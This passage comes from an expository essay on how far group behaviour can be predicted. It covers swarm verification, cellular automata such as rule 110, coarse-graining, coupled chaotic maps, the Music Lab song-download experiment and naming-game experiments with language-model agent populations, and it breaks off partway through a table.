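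The method follows one robot in full detail. For the rest, it records only which states contain at least one robot, not how many. When a robot leaves a state, the abstract model allows for the state to be empty or to still contain other robots. There are only finitely many such records, however large the swarm is. Everything a real swarm can do corresponds to something in the abstract model, so if the property holds there, it holds for swarms of every size. A failure in the abstract model is inconclusive, though, because the model doesn't count robots and may let more leave a state than entered it.

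For the alpha algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid, the property failed in the abstract model. The program then searched for a cutoff by comparing abstract models with real swarms. The real swarm had to be able to reproduce the relevant abstract behaviour, and additional robots could never block a move that all the robots have to make together. A swarm of three robots met both conditions, so the cutoff was three. Separate checks showed that the property holds for two robots but fails for one and three. Because three is the cutoff, the property also fails for every larger swarm. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes and checking three robots took about 15 seconds, whereas a direct check of seven robots ran out of time.

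This result can be shown without a computer. In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's model, all the robots start in the same square and there is no collision avoidance. Suppose α is 1, and one robot heads west while the rest head east. After one step the lone robot is two squares from the others, so it turns round and follows them at that distance for ever. The others still detect one another, so they never turn back. The same argument works for any swarm of at least three robots. But the computer's cutoff covers every property of a single robot that Kouvaros and Lomuscio's logic can express, including properties that hold and so have no failing run to find.

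The method is not guaranteed to work on other swarms. Some have no cutoff in Kouvaros and Lomuscio's sense, and the search may then never end.

Here, "fails" means only that at least one possible run loses a robot permanently, however rarely that happens. For someone deploying 40 robots, the frequency may matter more. Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* extends the approach to swarms whose robots behave partly at random. The general question is undecidable for these swarms too, so the procedure also answers only some cases.

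#### Behaviour that needs a minimum number

Some useful behaviour appears only in larger groups. Dixon and colleagues mention an algorithm that makes a swarm drift towards a light, but typically only with at least five robots. Checking two or three robots would wrongly suggest that the algorithm doesn't work.

In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), Kouvaros and Lomuscio looked for such thresholds, where a swarm has a property once it is large enough. They describe their procedure as sound and complete, meaning it never gives a wrong answer and can settle every case within its scope. They applied it to the beta algorithm. The procedure covers only the kind of swarm that the paper defines, so it does not contradict Apt and Kozen.

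At the verification conference VMCAI in January 2025, Eichler, Jacobs and Weil-Kennedy presented work on systems for which it is precise to record only whether a state is empty or occupied. For these systems, a failure in the abstract model is conclusive.

### From the grid to real robots

Unlike the robots in these models, real robots move through continuous space and have sensors that become unreliable near the limit of their range. Dixon and colleagues mostly set the step length, collision-avoidance distance and radio range to the same value, although on real robots the radio range is usually the longest of the three and the step the shortest. Kouvaros and Lomuscio say that their method cannot handle collision avoidance because it requires a finite environment. The method also assumes that every robot is a copy of one fixed template. A robot that learned would change its own rule, so the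 template would need states for every rule the robot might learn, possibly an enormous number.

The grid's joined edges can also give misleading results, because two robots that drive apart may meet again on the other side, which would never happen on open ground. Dixon and colleagues proved that, when all the robots move at once, a failing trace that does not depend on the edges carries over to every larger grid. They also used the settings from their failing traces in a NetLogo simulation without the small grid and saw the same kinds of failure. Although a single run can show that a failure is real, no number of successful runs can show that a guarantee proved in the model also holds for physical robots.

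This helps explain why formal methods have had limited practical use here. Inverso and colleagues, who want these methods used more, say that simulation is still the most widely used approach to collective behaviour and that applications of formal methods hardly go beyond simple examples. One compromise they describe is to check a small system exhaustively and simulate a large one. Markets are even harder to verify than swarms because traders differ from one another and can join or leave at any time.

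Machine-written proofs could remove part of the difficulty. A computer can check a finished formal proof even in areas where no general method can find one, so the designer does not have to trust the program that wrote it. Much of the work in proving a property for swarms of any size is finding an invariant, a statement that remains true at every step, such as "the last robot is two squares behind the others". A program good at suggesting invariants would weaken the objection that somebody has to think of each proof. Apt and Kozen's theorem implies that any such program would still leave some cases unsettled. It also could not have determined whether Dixon and colleagues should model their robots as moving at the same time or taking turns, because that depended on how often the real robots check for neighbours.

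## Cellular automata: systems that may have to be run to be known

In the model that Dixon and colleagues came to prefer, all the robots move at once and follow the same rule. A cellular automaton works in much the same way, but its agents, called cells, stay in place and change only their state. The Game of Life is one example, and the elementary cellular automata are simpler ones. Each consists of an endless row of cells holding 0 or 1, and at every step each cell takes a new value that depends on its current value and those of its two nearest neighbours.

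Three cells can hold eight combinations of 0s and 1s. A rule gives the middle cell a new value for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 elementary rules. Stephen Wolfram, who studied them systematically in the 1980s, numbered each rule by writing its eight new values in a fixed order and reading them as a binary number. In rule 110, they are 01101110, which is binary for 110:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
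|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, puts the rule in a sentence. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and every other cell stays as it is. A row with a single 1 develops like this:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
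| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 |

In step 3, the middle one of the three 1s has a 1 on each side, so it becomes 0. In step 4, it has a 1 to its right, so it becomes 1 again.

Part of the pattern can be predicted without running the automaton. At each step, the leftmost 1 has only 0s to its left, so it stays 1 and the cell to its left becomes 1. The original 1 also stays 1, because the cell to its right is always 0. After a million steps the pattern will therefore be 1,000,001 cells wide, with a 1 at each end. No similarly simple argument gives the values of the cells in between.

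### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no way of finding its outcome takes much less computation than running it. The word "much" is needed because a more complicated rule can always carry out several steps at once, as he acknowledges on Wolfram Science, the website of his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002). Rule 128 is reducible. Under this rule, a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step, so a run of 1s loses a cell at each end at every step. One can therefore work out that a run of 100 disappears after 50 steps without running the rule.

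Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, sorted one-dimensional automata into four classes by their behaviour. Class 1 automata settle into an unchanging state, class 2 automata produce repeating or nested patterns, and class 3 automata produce patterns that look random. In class 4, which includes rule 110, small structures travel across a regular background and interact. Wolfram conjectured that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible.

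Wolfram's case rests partly on pictures of automata in which no shortcut is visible, and partly on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple can carry out any computation. On Wolfram Science, he writes that he expects perhaps 27 of the 256 elementary rules to be able to do so. (Fromm counts only 2–5% of them as really complex, but by a different standard.) The principle is not a theorem, and Wolfram found one class of systems that look complicated but have a shortcut, though he suspects they are very rare. The pictures are weak evidence too, because formal results can take a long time to find. Nobody proved the limit on the size of the blocks in Schelling's model until four decades after he published it.

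### Rule 110 as a computer

For rule 110 there is more than pictures. Cook, in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004), proved Wolfram's conjecture that this rule can carry out any computation. The proof uses gliders, which are small patterns that travel along the row and change when they collide. Cook arranged them to imitate a simple machine called a cyclic tag system, which has a string of Ys and Ns and a fixed list of shorter strings. At each step the machine deletes the first symbol of its string. If that symbol was a Y, it adds the current item on the list to the end. Either way it moves on to the next item, returning to the top after the last. With the list "YYY, N" and the starting string Y, it produces

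Y → YYY → YYN → YNYYY → NYYYN → YYYN → …

Some cyclic tag systems can imitate any computer. In Cook's construction, the middle of the starting row holds the string, a repeating pattern to the right supplies the list repeatedly, and a repeating pattern to the left sends in gliders that fix new symbols in place. His 2009 paper shows how to turn any program into a starting row from which the sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the program halts. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no method can tell for every such row whether the sequence will appear.

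*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the construction in the rule 110 proof works for a restricted class of cyclic tag systems and needs suitable starting rows. The patterns on both sides of the row must also repeat forever. The proof therefore does not show that rule 110 is hard to predict from a row with a single 1 or from a random row.

Undecidability concerns whether something ever happens, whereas irreducibility concerns how long it takes to find out what happens by a given time. A question about the first million steps is always decidable, as it was for GASP systems. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) treats "irreducible" and "undecidable" as interchangeable for lack of a better definition, but the difference matters here. Cook's original construction was thought to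 need exponentially more steps than the program it imitates, so a shortcut might have skipped most of them. Neary and Woods showed in 2006 that the number of steps grows only as a power of the program's running time. Some problems are known to take exponential time on any computer, so no method that runs in about as many steps as t has digits can always tell whether a given sequence appears within t steps. A more modest shortcut, taking perhaps √t steps instead of t, could still exist.

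"There is no shortcut" can therefore mean three things. The first is that no single method predicts every cellular automaton, which follows if even one automaton can imitate any computer. The second is that no method answers every question about a particular rule. Cook proved this for rule 110, and Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of no other elementary rule with such a proof. The third is that no method answers a particular question about a particular rule, and whether this is true depends on the question.

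Rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010, whatever the starting row. Call the five cells A to E, and suppose that they have just become 01010. Since C became 0, either C and D were both 0, or B, C and D were all 1.

- If C and D were both 0, D became 1 only because E was 1. But E had a 0 to its left, so it stayed 1, when it should have become 0.
- If B, C and D were all 1, then A had a 1 to its right. A became 0, so it must have been 1, since a 0 there would have become 1. B was then between two 1s and became 0, when it should have become 1.

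This settles a question about the whole infinite future of a rule that can carry out any computation.

### Coarse-graining

Physicists rarely want to know the state of every particle. In 2004 Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether automata that look irreducible become predictable when one ignores some of the detail. Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description by one with fewer variables that follows a rule of its own. Their procedure has three parts:

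1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a projection P, which turns each possible block into a single coarse cell.
3. Look for a coarse rule that gives the same result whether one runs the original for N steps and then projects, or projects first and runs the coarse rule for one step.

If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are neighbouring blocks, f is the original rule and g is the coarse rule, the last condition is

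P(fᴺ(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = g(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃)),

where fᴺ means N steps of f. The equation must hold exactly for every possible choice of blocks.

Rule 146 belongs to class 3 and looks random. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. Israeli and Goldenfeld took blocks of three and projected 111 to 1 and every other block to 0. The coarse rule turned out to be rule 128, the one whose runs of 1s simply shrink. A short run shows the two rules agreeing:

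| Step of rule 146 | Row in blocks of three | Coarse row |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 000 111 111 111 000 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 001 011 111 110 100 | |
| 2 | 010 001 111 100 010 | |
| 3 | 101 010 111 010 101 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

One step of rule 128 also takes 01110 to 00100. The two results always agree because, under rule 146, three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row. If the middle cell had been 0, it could have become 1 only with exactly one neighbour at 1, but that neighbour, with a 0 beside it, would have become 0. So the middle cell was 1, and it could stay 1 only if both its neighbours were 1. They could stay 1 only if the cells on their far sides were 1 too. Each step back adds two 1s, so three steps earlier a block of three 1s must have been nine 1s, which fill three blocks.

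Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including rules from all four classes. They found none for the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents made by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both. Rule 154 and its equivalents are in class 2, so a rule can be hard to coarse-grain without looking random.

*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) made the search faster by abandoning a projection as soon as part of it broke the condition. Blocks of seven cells have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ projections onto 0 and 1, and trying them all at a millisecond each would take about 10²⁸ years. Song and Grochow's program covered every block size up to seven on a laptop. It found no elementary coarse version for 20 rules, which were the same 16, plus four that Israeli and Goldenfeld had coarse-grained.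 Nobody knows whether the 16 have coarse versions at larger block sizes. Proving that a coarse version does not exist is among the open problems Song and Grochow list.

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that larger blocks would work. The table of what each combination of blocks does grows enormously with block size, but the original rule's eight values determine all of it, so it is full of regularities. In their experiments with randomly generated rules, projections worked more often when the table was more regular. They do not prove that this holds for every rule.

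### What the coarse description loses

The count of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes coarse versions that reveal almost nothing about the original rules. For rule 110, for example, Israeli and Goldenfeld project the block 01010 to 1 and all other five-cell blocks to 0. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so every coarse cell is 0 after the first coarse step, and the coarse rule is rule 0, which turns every cell to 0. Song and Grochow note that a coarse version of this kind exists whenever some block can never appear. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call this result trivial, but *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports only that rule 110 became a much simpler, predictable system.

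They also found coarse versions of rule 110 that keep nearly all of its information. With blocks of six cells, they could merge two of the 64 possible blocks because the difference between them has no lasting effect. The resulting automaton has 63 states per cell and is as hard to predict in the long run as rule 110. With blocks of 12, they could eliminate 1,131 of 4,096 states, which reduces the computation needed, but the undecidable questions remain undecidable. Of the reported coarse versions, only those that discard nearly all of rule 110's information are predictable.

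Rule 146 is a better case, though its coarse version also leaves out most of what happens. In the example above, the coarse row is all 0s after one more coarse step, but the detailed pattern goes on forever because its outermost 1s keep spreading. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed one small segment of a starting row and found that the effects spread without limit, while the coarse row stayed the same. Rule 128 is sufficient for predicting solid runs of 1s, but it is useless for predicting an individual cell.

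Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, has a useful coarse description. Each 1 is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the road into pairs of cells and recorded only whether each pair held no cars, one or two. These counts follow their own rule, and they mostly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. The coarse description loses the cars' exact positions, which a traffic planner may not need.

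Israeli and Goldenfeld found a more substantial example of an undecidable system with a predictable coarse version in a 14-state automaton by Albert and Culik, which can simulate every other cellular automaton. Albert and Culik had left part of its rule unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by having cells keep their state, and found a four-state coarse version in which nothing ever changes. It records some lasting structures but leaves out the computation around them.

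### A magnet whose magnetization is undecidable

Israeli and Goldenfeld could try many projections and keep whichever worked, but a physicist usually wants to know a particular quantity, such as how strongly a material is magnetized. Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues proved in *More Really is Different* (2008) that some such quantities are undecidable even when all the local interactions are known. The title refers to "More Is Different", a 1972 article in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large systems can have properties that are difficult or impossible to deduce from their parts.

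They used the Ising lattice, a standard model that represents a magnet as a grid of spins. Each spin is 0 or 1 and interacts with its four neighbours. The interactions determine the energy of every arrangement, and an arrangement with the lowest energy is called a ground state. Their grid is infinite, but one finite block of interactions repeats across it, so a short description specifies everything except the top row, which an external magnetic field sets.

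Gu and colleagues could encode any logical operation in a block of spins whose lowest-energy arrangement, or ground state, has the inputs along one edge and the correct outputs along the opposite edge. They fitted these blocks together so that each layer of the lattice holds the next step of a cellular automaton. The top row is the starting row, and the lattice's ground state records the complete run from top to bottom.

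Magnetization is the share of spins that are 1. Gu and colleagues connected it to the automaton by adding "magnifier" blocks, which pass on a cell's value and also fill with 1s or 0s depending on that value. If the magnifiers are large enough, they outweigh the other spins, and the magnetization shows whether more or less than half the automaton's cells are 1, averaged over the whole run. In some automata that average can depend on the result of a computation, for example if a particular result sets off unlimited growth. No method can therefore calculate the magnetization of every such lattice, because it would also solve problems that have no general method of solution. Similar constructions work for correlations between distant spins and several other large-scale quantities.

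Gu and colleagues acknowledge that many periodic Ising lattices are soluble, so the result does not make every magnet unpredictable. Their theorem rules out any single method that works for all lattices, but they overstate this when they write that a law governing such quantities "cannot be deduced from first principles". They add that there must be at least one particular lattice whose magnetization nobody can prove, but this does not show that any real material resembles that lattice. The result is not an example of strong emergence, because the interactions and the top row still determine the magnetization.

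A more serious objection is that real magnets are finite, and one can in principle calculate the ground state of a finite lattice. Gu and colleagues reply that physicists need infinite models to understand real materials, because concepts such as phase transitions apply exactly only in the infinite limit. This justifies studying infinite lattices, but it does not make finite ones undecidable. The theorem does imply, however, that a large finite sample can be misleading. If the encoded computation finishes after a trillion layers and then sets off unlimited growth, the first billion layers may not indicate the final average, and no general formula gives the number of layers needed.

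Physicists have since proved similar results for quantum systems. *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) builds on earlier work, including a 2015 *Nature* paper on the spectral gap, the difference in energy between a system's ground state and its next-lowest state.

### Which questions need no run

Israeli and Goldenfeld start with a rule and look for a question about it that is easy to answer, while Gu and colleagues start with a question and build a lattice that makes it hard to answer, so their results are compatible. Whether one has to run a system therefore depends on both the rule and the question, and calling the system "irreducible" isn't enough to establish that one must run it.

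One can answer a question without running the system if a short argument from the local rule covers every case. The proof about 01010 works this way, as does the proof that a firewall on Schelling's ring never breaks. One can also avoid running the full system if some quantity follows a simpler rule of its own, as the solid runs in rule 146 and the car counts in rule 184 do. But somebody has to find that quantity first, and it may not be the one they wanted to know.

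For other questions with a time limit, running the system always gives an answer and may be the quickest way to get one. If a question is about the indefinite future and its answer can depend on the result of any computation the system might carry out, no method works for every starting state, and running the system may never give an answer.

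## Coupled chaotic units and song downloads: when a larger sample does not improve the forecast

We can sometimes use statistics to predict how a group will behave even when we cannot predict what its members will do. No one can say how a particular coin will land, but the share of heads in 10,000 tosses will almost certainly be between 48% and 52%. This forecast requires no proof or simulation, but it does require the tosses to be independent, meaning that knowing the result of one does not help us predict the others.

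By the law of large numbers, the average of such independent units approaches its expected value as their number grows. If each unit has a standard deviation of σ (its typical distance from its mean), the typical error of an average of N units is σ/√N. A coin scored as 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the typical error is 0.05 for 100 coins and 0.005 for 10,000. By the central limit theorem, these errors roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.

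Units that affect one another may not be independent. Suppose that every pair has a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for independent units and 1 for units that always move together. The typical error of the average is then

σ √(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ).

The first term under the root vanishes as N grows, but the second approaches ρ. With σ at 0.5, a correlation of only 0.01 has a large effect:

| Number of units | Error if independent | Error if ρ = 0.01 |
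|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.050 |

A correlation this weak between any two units would be hard to notice, but it makes a million units no more informative than 100 independent ones.

### Kaneko's coupled maps

In 1990 the physicist Kunihiko Kaneko reported a simple system in which this happens although the units appear to move independently. Kaneko (1994), in *Remarks on the mean field dynamics of networks of chaotic elements*, gives the rule as

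xₙ₊₁(i) = (1 − ε) f(xₙ(i)) + (ε/N) Σⱼ f(xₙ(j)), with f(x) = 1 − ax².

Here xₙ(i) is the state of unit i at step n, and f is the rule a unit would follow on its own. The sum runs over all N units, so every unit is pulled towards the same average. The strength of the pull is ε. When ε is 0, the units do not affect one another, and when it is 1, they all take the same value after a single step.

For many values of a, the rule f is chaotic, meaning small differences grow quickly. With a at 1.9 and no coupling, units that start at 0.5 and 0.501 are at 0.525 and 0.523 after one step, but at 0.59 and 0.04 after eleven. If the coupling is weak, chaos keeps the units from synchronizing. One would then expect the variance (the squared standard deviation) of their average to shrink in proportion to 1/N.

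Kaneko found that fluctuations in the average of coupled chaotic units shrank as the number of units, N, increased, but only up to a certain N. The distribution of the average stayed close to normal, so its shape did not reveal that the fluctuations had stopped shrinking.

Later simulations showed that the effect depends on the settings. *Phenomenology of Globally Coupled Map Lattice and its Extension* compares groups of different sizes at a = 1.9 and ε = 0.08. With 30 units, the average was distributed just as it would be without coupling. In larger groups the law of large numbers failed, and as the groups grew further, the distribution also stopped being normal. The paper also reports settings at which the law approximately holds even for large groups, and others at which it fails even for small ones.

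### Coordination through the shared average

If the average is slightly high at one step, it shifts every unit by the same amount at the next. Because all the units share this shift, it does not cancel out in the average as random differences between units mostly do, however many units there are. Whether the shift fades depends on how the units respond.

Kaneko tested this by supposing that the average stays at some constant value, h_in. He calculated how a unit's states would be distributed in the long run under that input, and then the average, h_out, that units with this distribution would produce. A constant average is possible only if h_out equals h_in. It is also stable only if a small change in h_in produces a smaller change in h_out, or

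|dh_out/dh_in| < 1.

Kaneko's rule fails this condition because it has "windows", narrow ranges of *a* in which a unit settles into a regular cycle instead of behaving chaotically. There are windows arbitrarily close to any value of *a* that gives chaos, and a change in the average affects a unit much as a change in *a* would. A tiny change in the average can therefore move all the units into or out of a window together.

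Kaneko called the result hidden coherence. Pikovsky and Kurths soon offered a different view, which Tanzi (2022) recounts in *Mean-Field Coupled Systems and Self-Consistent Transfer Operators*. Even with infinitely many units, the distribution of their states may never settle. It can repeat a cycle or wander, and the average moves with it. In a large finite group, the average follows this moving value closely. The variance is measured around a fixed long-run mean, so it includes this movement and stops shrinking as the group grows.

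Suppose the units' average alternates between 0.3 and 0.5. Always forecasting the long-run mean of 0.4 will give an error of about 0.1, whether there are a thousand units or a million. But someone who has noticed the alternation can forecast each value with an error that shrinks as the number of units grows. *Bifurcations in Globally Coupled Map Lattices* describes a periodic case like this as only "apparently" violating the law of large numbers.

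Better forecasts therefore require a better model of how the average moves, not more units. Mean-field theory, which replaces each agent's particular partners with a statistical average, can supply such a model and has worked well for some populations of language-model agents. A cruder method is to plot each value of the average against the next. Tanzi describes some plots that show a few separate points, others that show a closed curve, and others with no visible structure. A few points indicate a cycle, which one can forecast far ahead. But Shibata and Kaneko (1998) confirmed in *Collective Chaos* that the average can itself be chaotic, in which case even a very good model is useful only for a limited time.

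#### How much a simulation can miss

Kaneko also tried the tent map, a rule whose graph is two straight lines meeting at a peak. It has no windows, and with sufficiently weak coupling it passed his stability test. The law of large numbers also held in his simulations. Ershov and Potapov later found that coupled tent maps can violate it too, though on a much smaller scale. For certain peak heights, they estimated fluctuations of about e^(−C/ε²) at any coupling strength ε, where C is a constant. If C were 1, this would be about 10⁻¹¹ when ε is 0.2 and 10⁻⁴⁴ when ε is 0.1, which no ordinary simulation would detect.

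An error of 10⁻⁴⁴ is too small to matter when forecasting a real system, but the same difficulty can matter more elsewhere. *Nonuniversal large-size asymptotics of the Lyapunov exponent in turbulent globally coupled maps* (2021) studies how fast small differences grow in coupled systems. It warns against relying on simulations alone, because the large-group behaviour sometimes appears only at sizes that are impractical to simulate. A designer who tests 100 agents and extrapolates to a million risks missing that behaviour.

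*Stochastically stable globally coupled maps with bistable thermodynamic limit* (2008) reports that Järvenpää and Keller proved the law holds for weakly coupled units whose rule is smooth and always stretches small differences. Kaneko's rule is outside this class because it compresses differences near zero, where its curve is flat.

### Noise that is not random

Adding random noise to the units can make their average steadier. Kaneko reports that noise above a certain threshold restores the law of large numbers, probably because it blurs the windows. Weaker noise helps only partly, and the variance shrinks as 1/N^β, with β below 1. If β were 0.5, a hundred times as many units would reduce the variance by a factor of ten instead of a hundred.

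*From Coupled Dynamical Systems to Biological Irreversibility* suggests using this effect to test for hidden coherence. Extra noise increases a system's fluctuations if its irregularity is random, but can reduce them if the irregularity comes from hidden coherence.

The noise has to differ from unit to unit. *Effect of noise on coupled chaotic systems* describes an experiment on uncoupled units in which the parameter *a* varied at random. When it varied separately for each unit, the variance of the average fell as 1/N. When every unit received the same variation, the variance levelled off. Units that never interact can therefore depart from the 1/N law if something outside affects them all, as the weather affects every ice-cream seller in a town.

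Edmonds (2009), in *The Nature of Noise*, argues that noise and randomness differ. People call something noise when it is unwanted or unexplained, and modellers often use random numbers in place of whatever they cannot explain. Edmonds proposes that noise can come from a signal outside the context being considered. Such a signal may have its own causes and patterns, so it is not guaranteed to average out. In Kaneko's model, a fixed rule produces all of the fluctuation, even though it looks like noise to anyone who sees only the average.

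London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed alarmingly under its first crowds in 2000, is a physical example. In the University of Bristol's *The London Millennium Bridge wobble finally explained*, the engineer John Macdonald says that the sideways forces from many people's footsteps do not cancel, because of positive feedback. The bridge connects the walkers much as the average connects Kaneko's units.

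Random numbers on a computer usually come from a fixed rule too, but treating them as random works well because they behave as if they were independent of one another. The unexplained part of a complex system may not behave this way, so this needs checking, for instance by seeing whether the error keeps shrinking as the sample grows. Noise also does not always make a system harder to predict. *The signal importance of noise* (Macy and Tsvetkova, 2015) reviews sociological studies that challenge the assumption that it does.

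### The Music Lab experiment

Unlike Kaneko's units, people choosing songs do not follow one known rule. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested whether people's influence on one another makes hits hard to predict. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants who chose to listen to a song had to rate it from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it.

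Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The experimenters randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, and participants saw only the counts from their own world. The experiment produced eight histories of the same market, whereas outside the laboratory we see only one.

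Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants who saw download counts saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much more conspicuous.

They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same share of downloads and approaches 1 if one song gets them all. In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts, and inequality was greater in the second run than in the first.

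The researchers measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share of downloads across all pairs of worlds. If a song received 2%, 3% and 5% of downloads in three worlds, the differences would be 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and its unpredictability would be 2 points. Because chance alone causes some difference between groups, they also split the participants who saw no download counts into two random halves, repeated this a thousand times, and measured the differences between the halves. In both runs, the worlds differed from one another more than the halves did, and they differed more in the second run than in the first.

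Quality still affected a song's success. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's popularity among participants who saw no download counts. They found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs varied most in their share of downloads, and songs of middling quality varied most in rank.

Social influence accounts for both the inequality in songs' success and the fact that the same song can succeed in one world and fail in another, because a song that happens to get a few early downloads attracts more listeners. An older explanation, that small differences in quality produce large differences in success, accounts only for the inequality. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants in which the experimenters inverted the songs' apparent popularity. For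 most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger outside the laboratory, where there is also marketing and media attention and people can talk to one another. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### Unpredictable outcomes and bad models

A forecast can fail because the same conditions lead to different outcomes. If a song gets 2% of downloads in one world and 6% in another, and nothing the forecaster knew beforehand distinguishes the two worlds, any single forecast will be wrong by at least 2 percentage points on average. A better model cannot reduce this minimum error without new information.

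A forecast can also fail because its model is wrong, even if the system produces the same outcome every time it starts from the same state. Kaneko's model without noise is such a system. Someone who forecasts a constant average for it is wrong because they assumed that the units were independent. A model that tracks the average as it changes would do better.

Repeating a run helps tell these cases apart. If the repetitions agree with each other but not with the forecast, the model is wrong. If they disagree, their spread limits how accurate a single forecast can be. A chaotic system can have both problems, since nobody can set its starting state exactly.

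Salganik and colleagues go somewhat further, writing that there are limits to prediction "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". Their experiment doesn't quite show this. The eight worlds had the same songs and statistically similar participants, but the participants were different people who arrived in a different order. Someone who knew when each participant would arrive and how they would respond to every possible set of download counts could in principle have predicted the result. The experiment does show that knowing the songs and the population's general tastes is not enough to predict the result, and a record company could not hope to know more than that.

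#### Forecasting the distribution

Even when we can't forecast an outcome, we can sometimes forecast how often each outcome will occur. Pólya's urn, a simple example, starts with one red ball and one black ball. We draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. Each red draw makes red more likely to be drawn again, much as a downloaded song attracts more downloads.

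After two draws, the chance of having drawn red twice is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blacks is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After n draws, every number of reds from 0 to n is equally likely. We know this distribution exactly, but it doesn't help us guess the final share of red in a particular urn. By contrast, in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads will be between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time.

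As we keep drawing from one urn, its share of red settles, so our forecasts for that urn improve. But even a million draws from it don't help us predict where the next urn will settle. If we didn't know the rule, we would have to watch many urns to learn the distribution. Similarly, we would need more Music Lab worlds to predict how a song would fare in a new one, because adding participants to a single world would help little.

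One long run can replace many short ones if the system keeps returning to all its typical kinds of behaviour, but coupled systems often don't. With some settings, Kaneko's tent maps split into two groups whose membership never changes, and the division might be 45 to 55 in one run and 40 to 60 in another. Tanzi cites an estimate that one system of N coupled oscillators has (N − 1)! different long-run patterns, which is 362,880 for ten oscillators. Watching one pattern for longer would not reveal the others.

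We can therefore predict a distribution if we know the rule well enough to calculate it, as with the urn, or if we have seen many comparable runs and the next one takes place under the same conditions. Schelling's forecast of five to eight blocks relied on such runs. *Towards the global* similarly concludes that only certain statistical properties are robust in chaotic models of social systems, and it applies this conclusion to interacting software agents. Software agents are easier to study because we can restart them a thousand times, while a record company can release each song only once.

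## Populations of language-model agents: predicting the group from one agent

A language-model agent is a program that describes its situation to a language model in a written prompt and acts on the reply. Nobody writes the rule that turns the prompt into a reply, so there is little to base a proof on. But researchers can put the same agent in the same situation thousands of times and count how often it takes each action. This gives them a response function, the measured probability that an agent takes an action given what it sees of the other agents. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have tried to use such measurements to predict how whole populations behave. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) distinguishes this work, which studies the agents themselves, from attempts to simulate people.

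### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of one language model play a naming game. At each step, two randomly picked agents each choose a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters match, both gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt contains the choices and results of its last five games and an instruction to maximise its own points, but no mention that it belongs to a larger group.

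With all four language models tested, the whole group ended up using a single letter. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from all 26 letters also agreed on one. The convention is emergent, since the agents were not told to form one, but a simple mathematical model of the naming game had already predicted it.

More surprisingly, the groups favoured some letters over others, and the favourites differed between language models, although the simple model gives every letter the same chance of winning. Sometimes the behaviour of a single agent explained the group's preference. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents with no memory overwhelmingly picked A, and their groups settled on A. But with a ten-letter list that left out A, groups of Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still favoured particular letters, even though the agents showed no significant preference in their first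 game.

To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, and measured which letter a Llama 3.1 agent chose after different histories. In the table below, the mirror image of a history swaps Q and M throughout. An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same number in both columns.

| What the agent remembers | Chance of choosing M | Chance of choosing Q after the mirror image |
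|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.508 | 0.492 |
| Chose Q, partner chose M | 0.951 | 0.995 |
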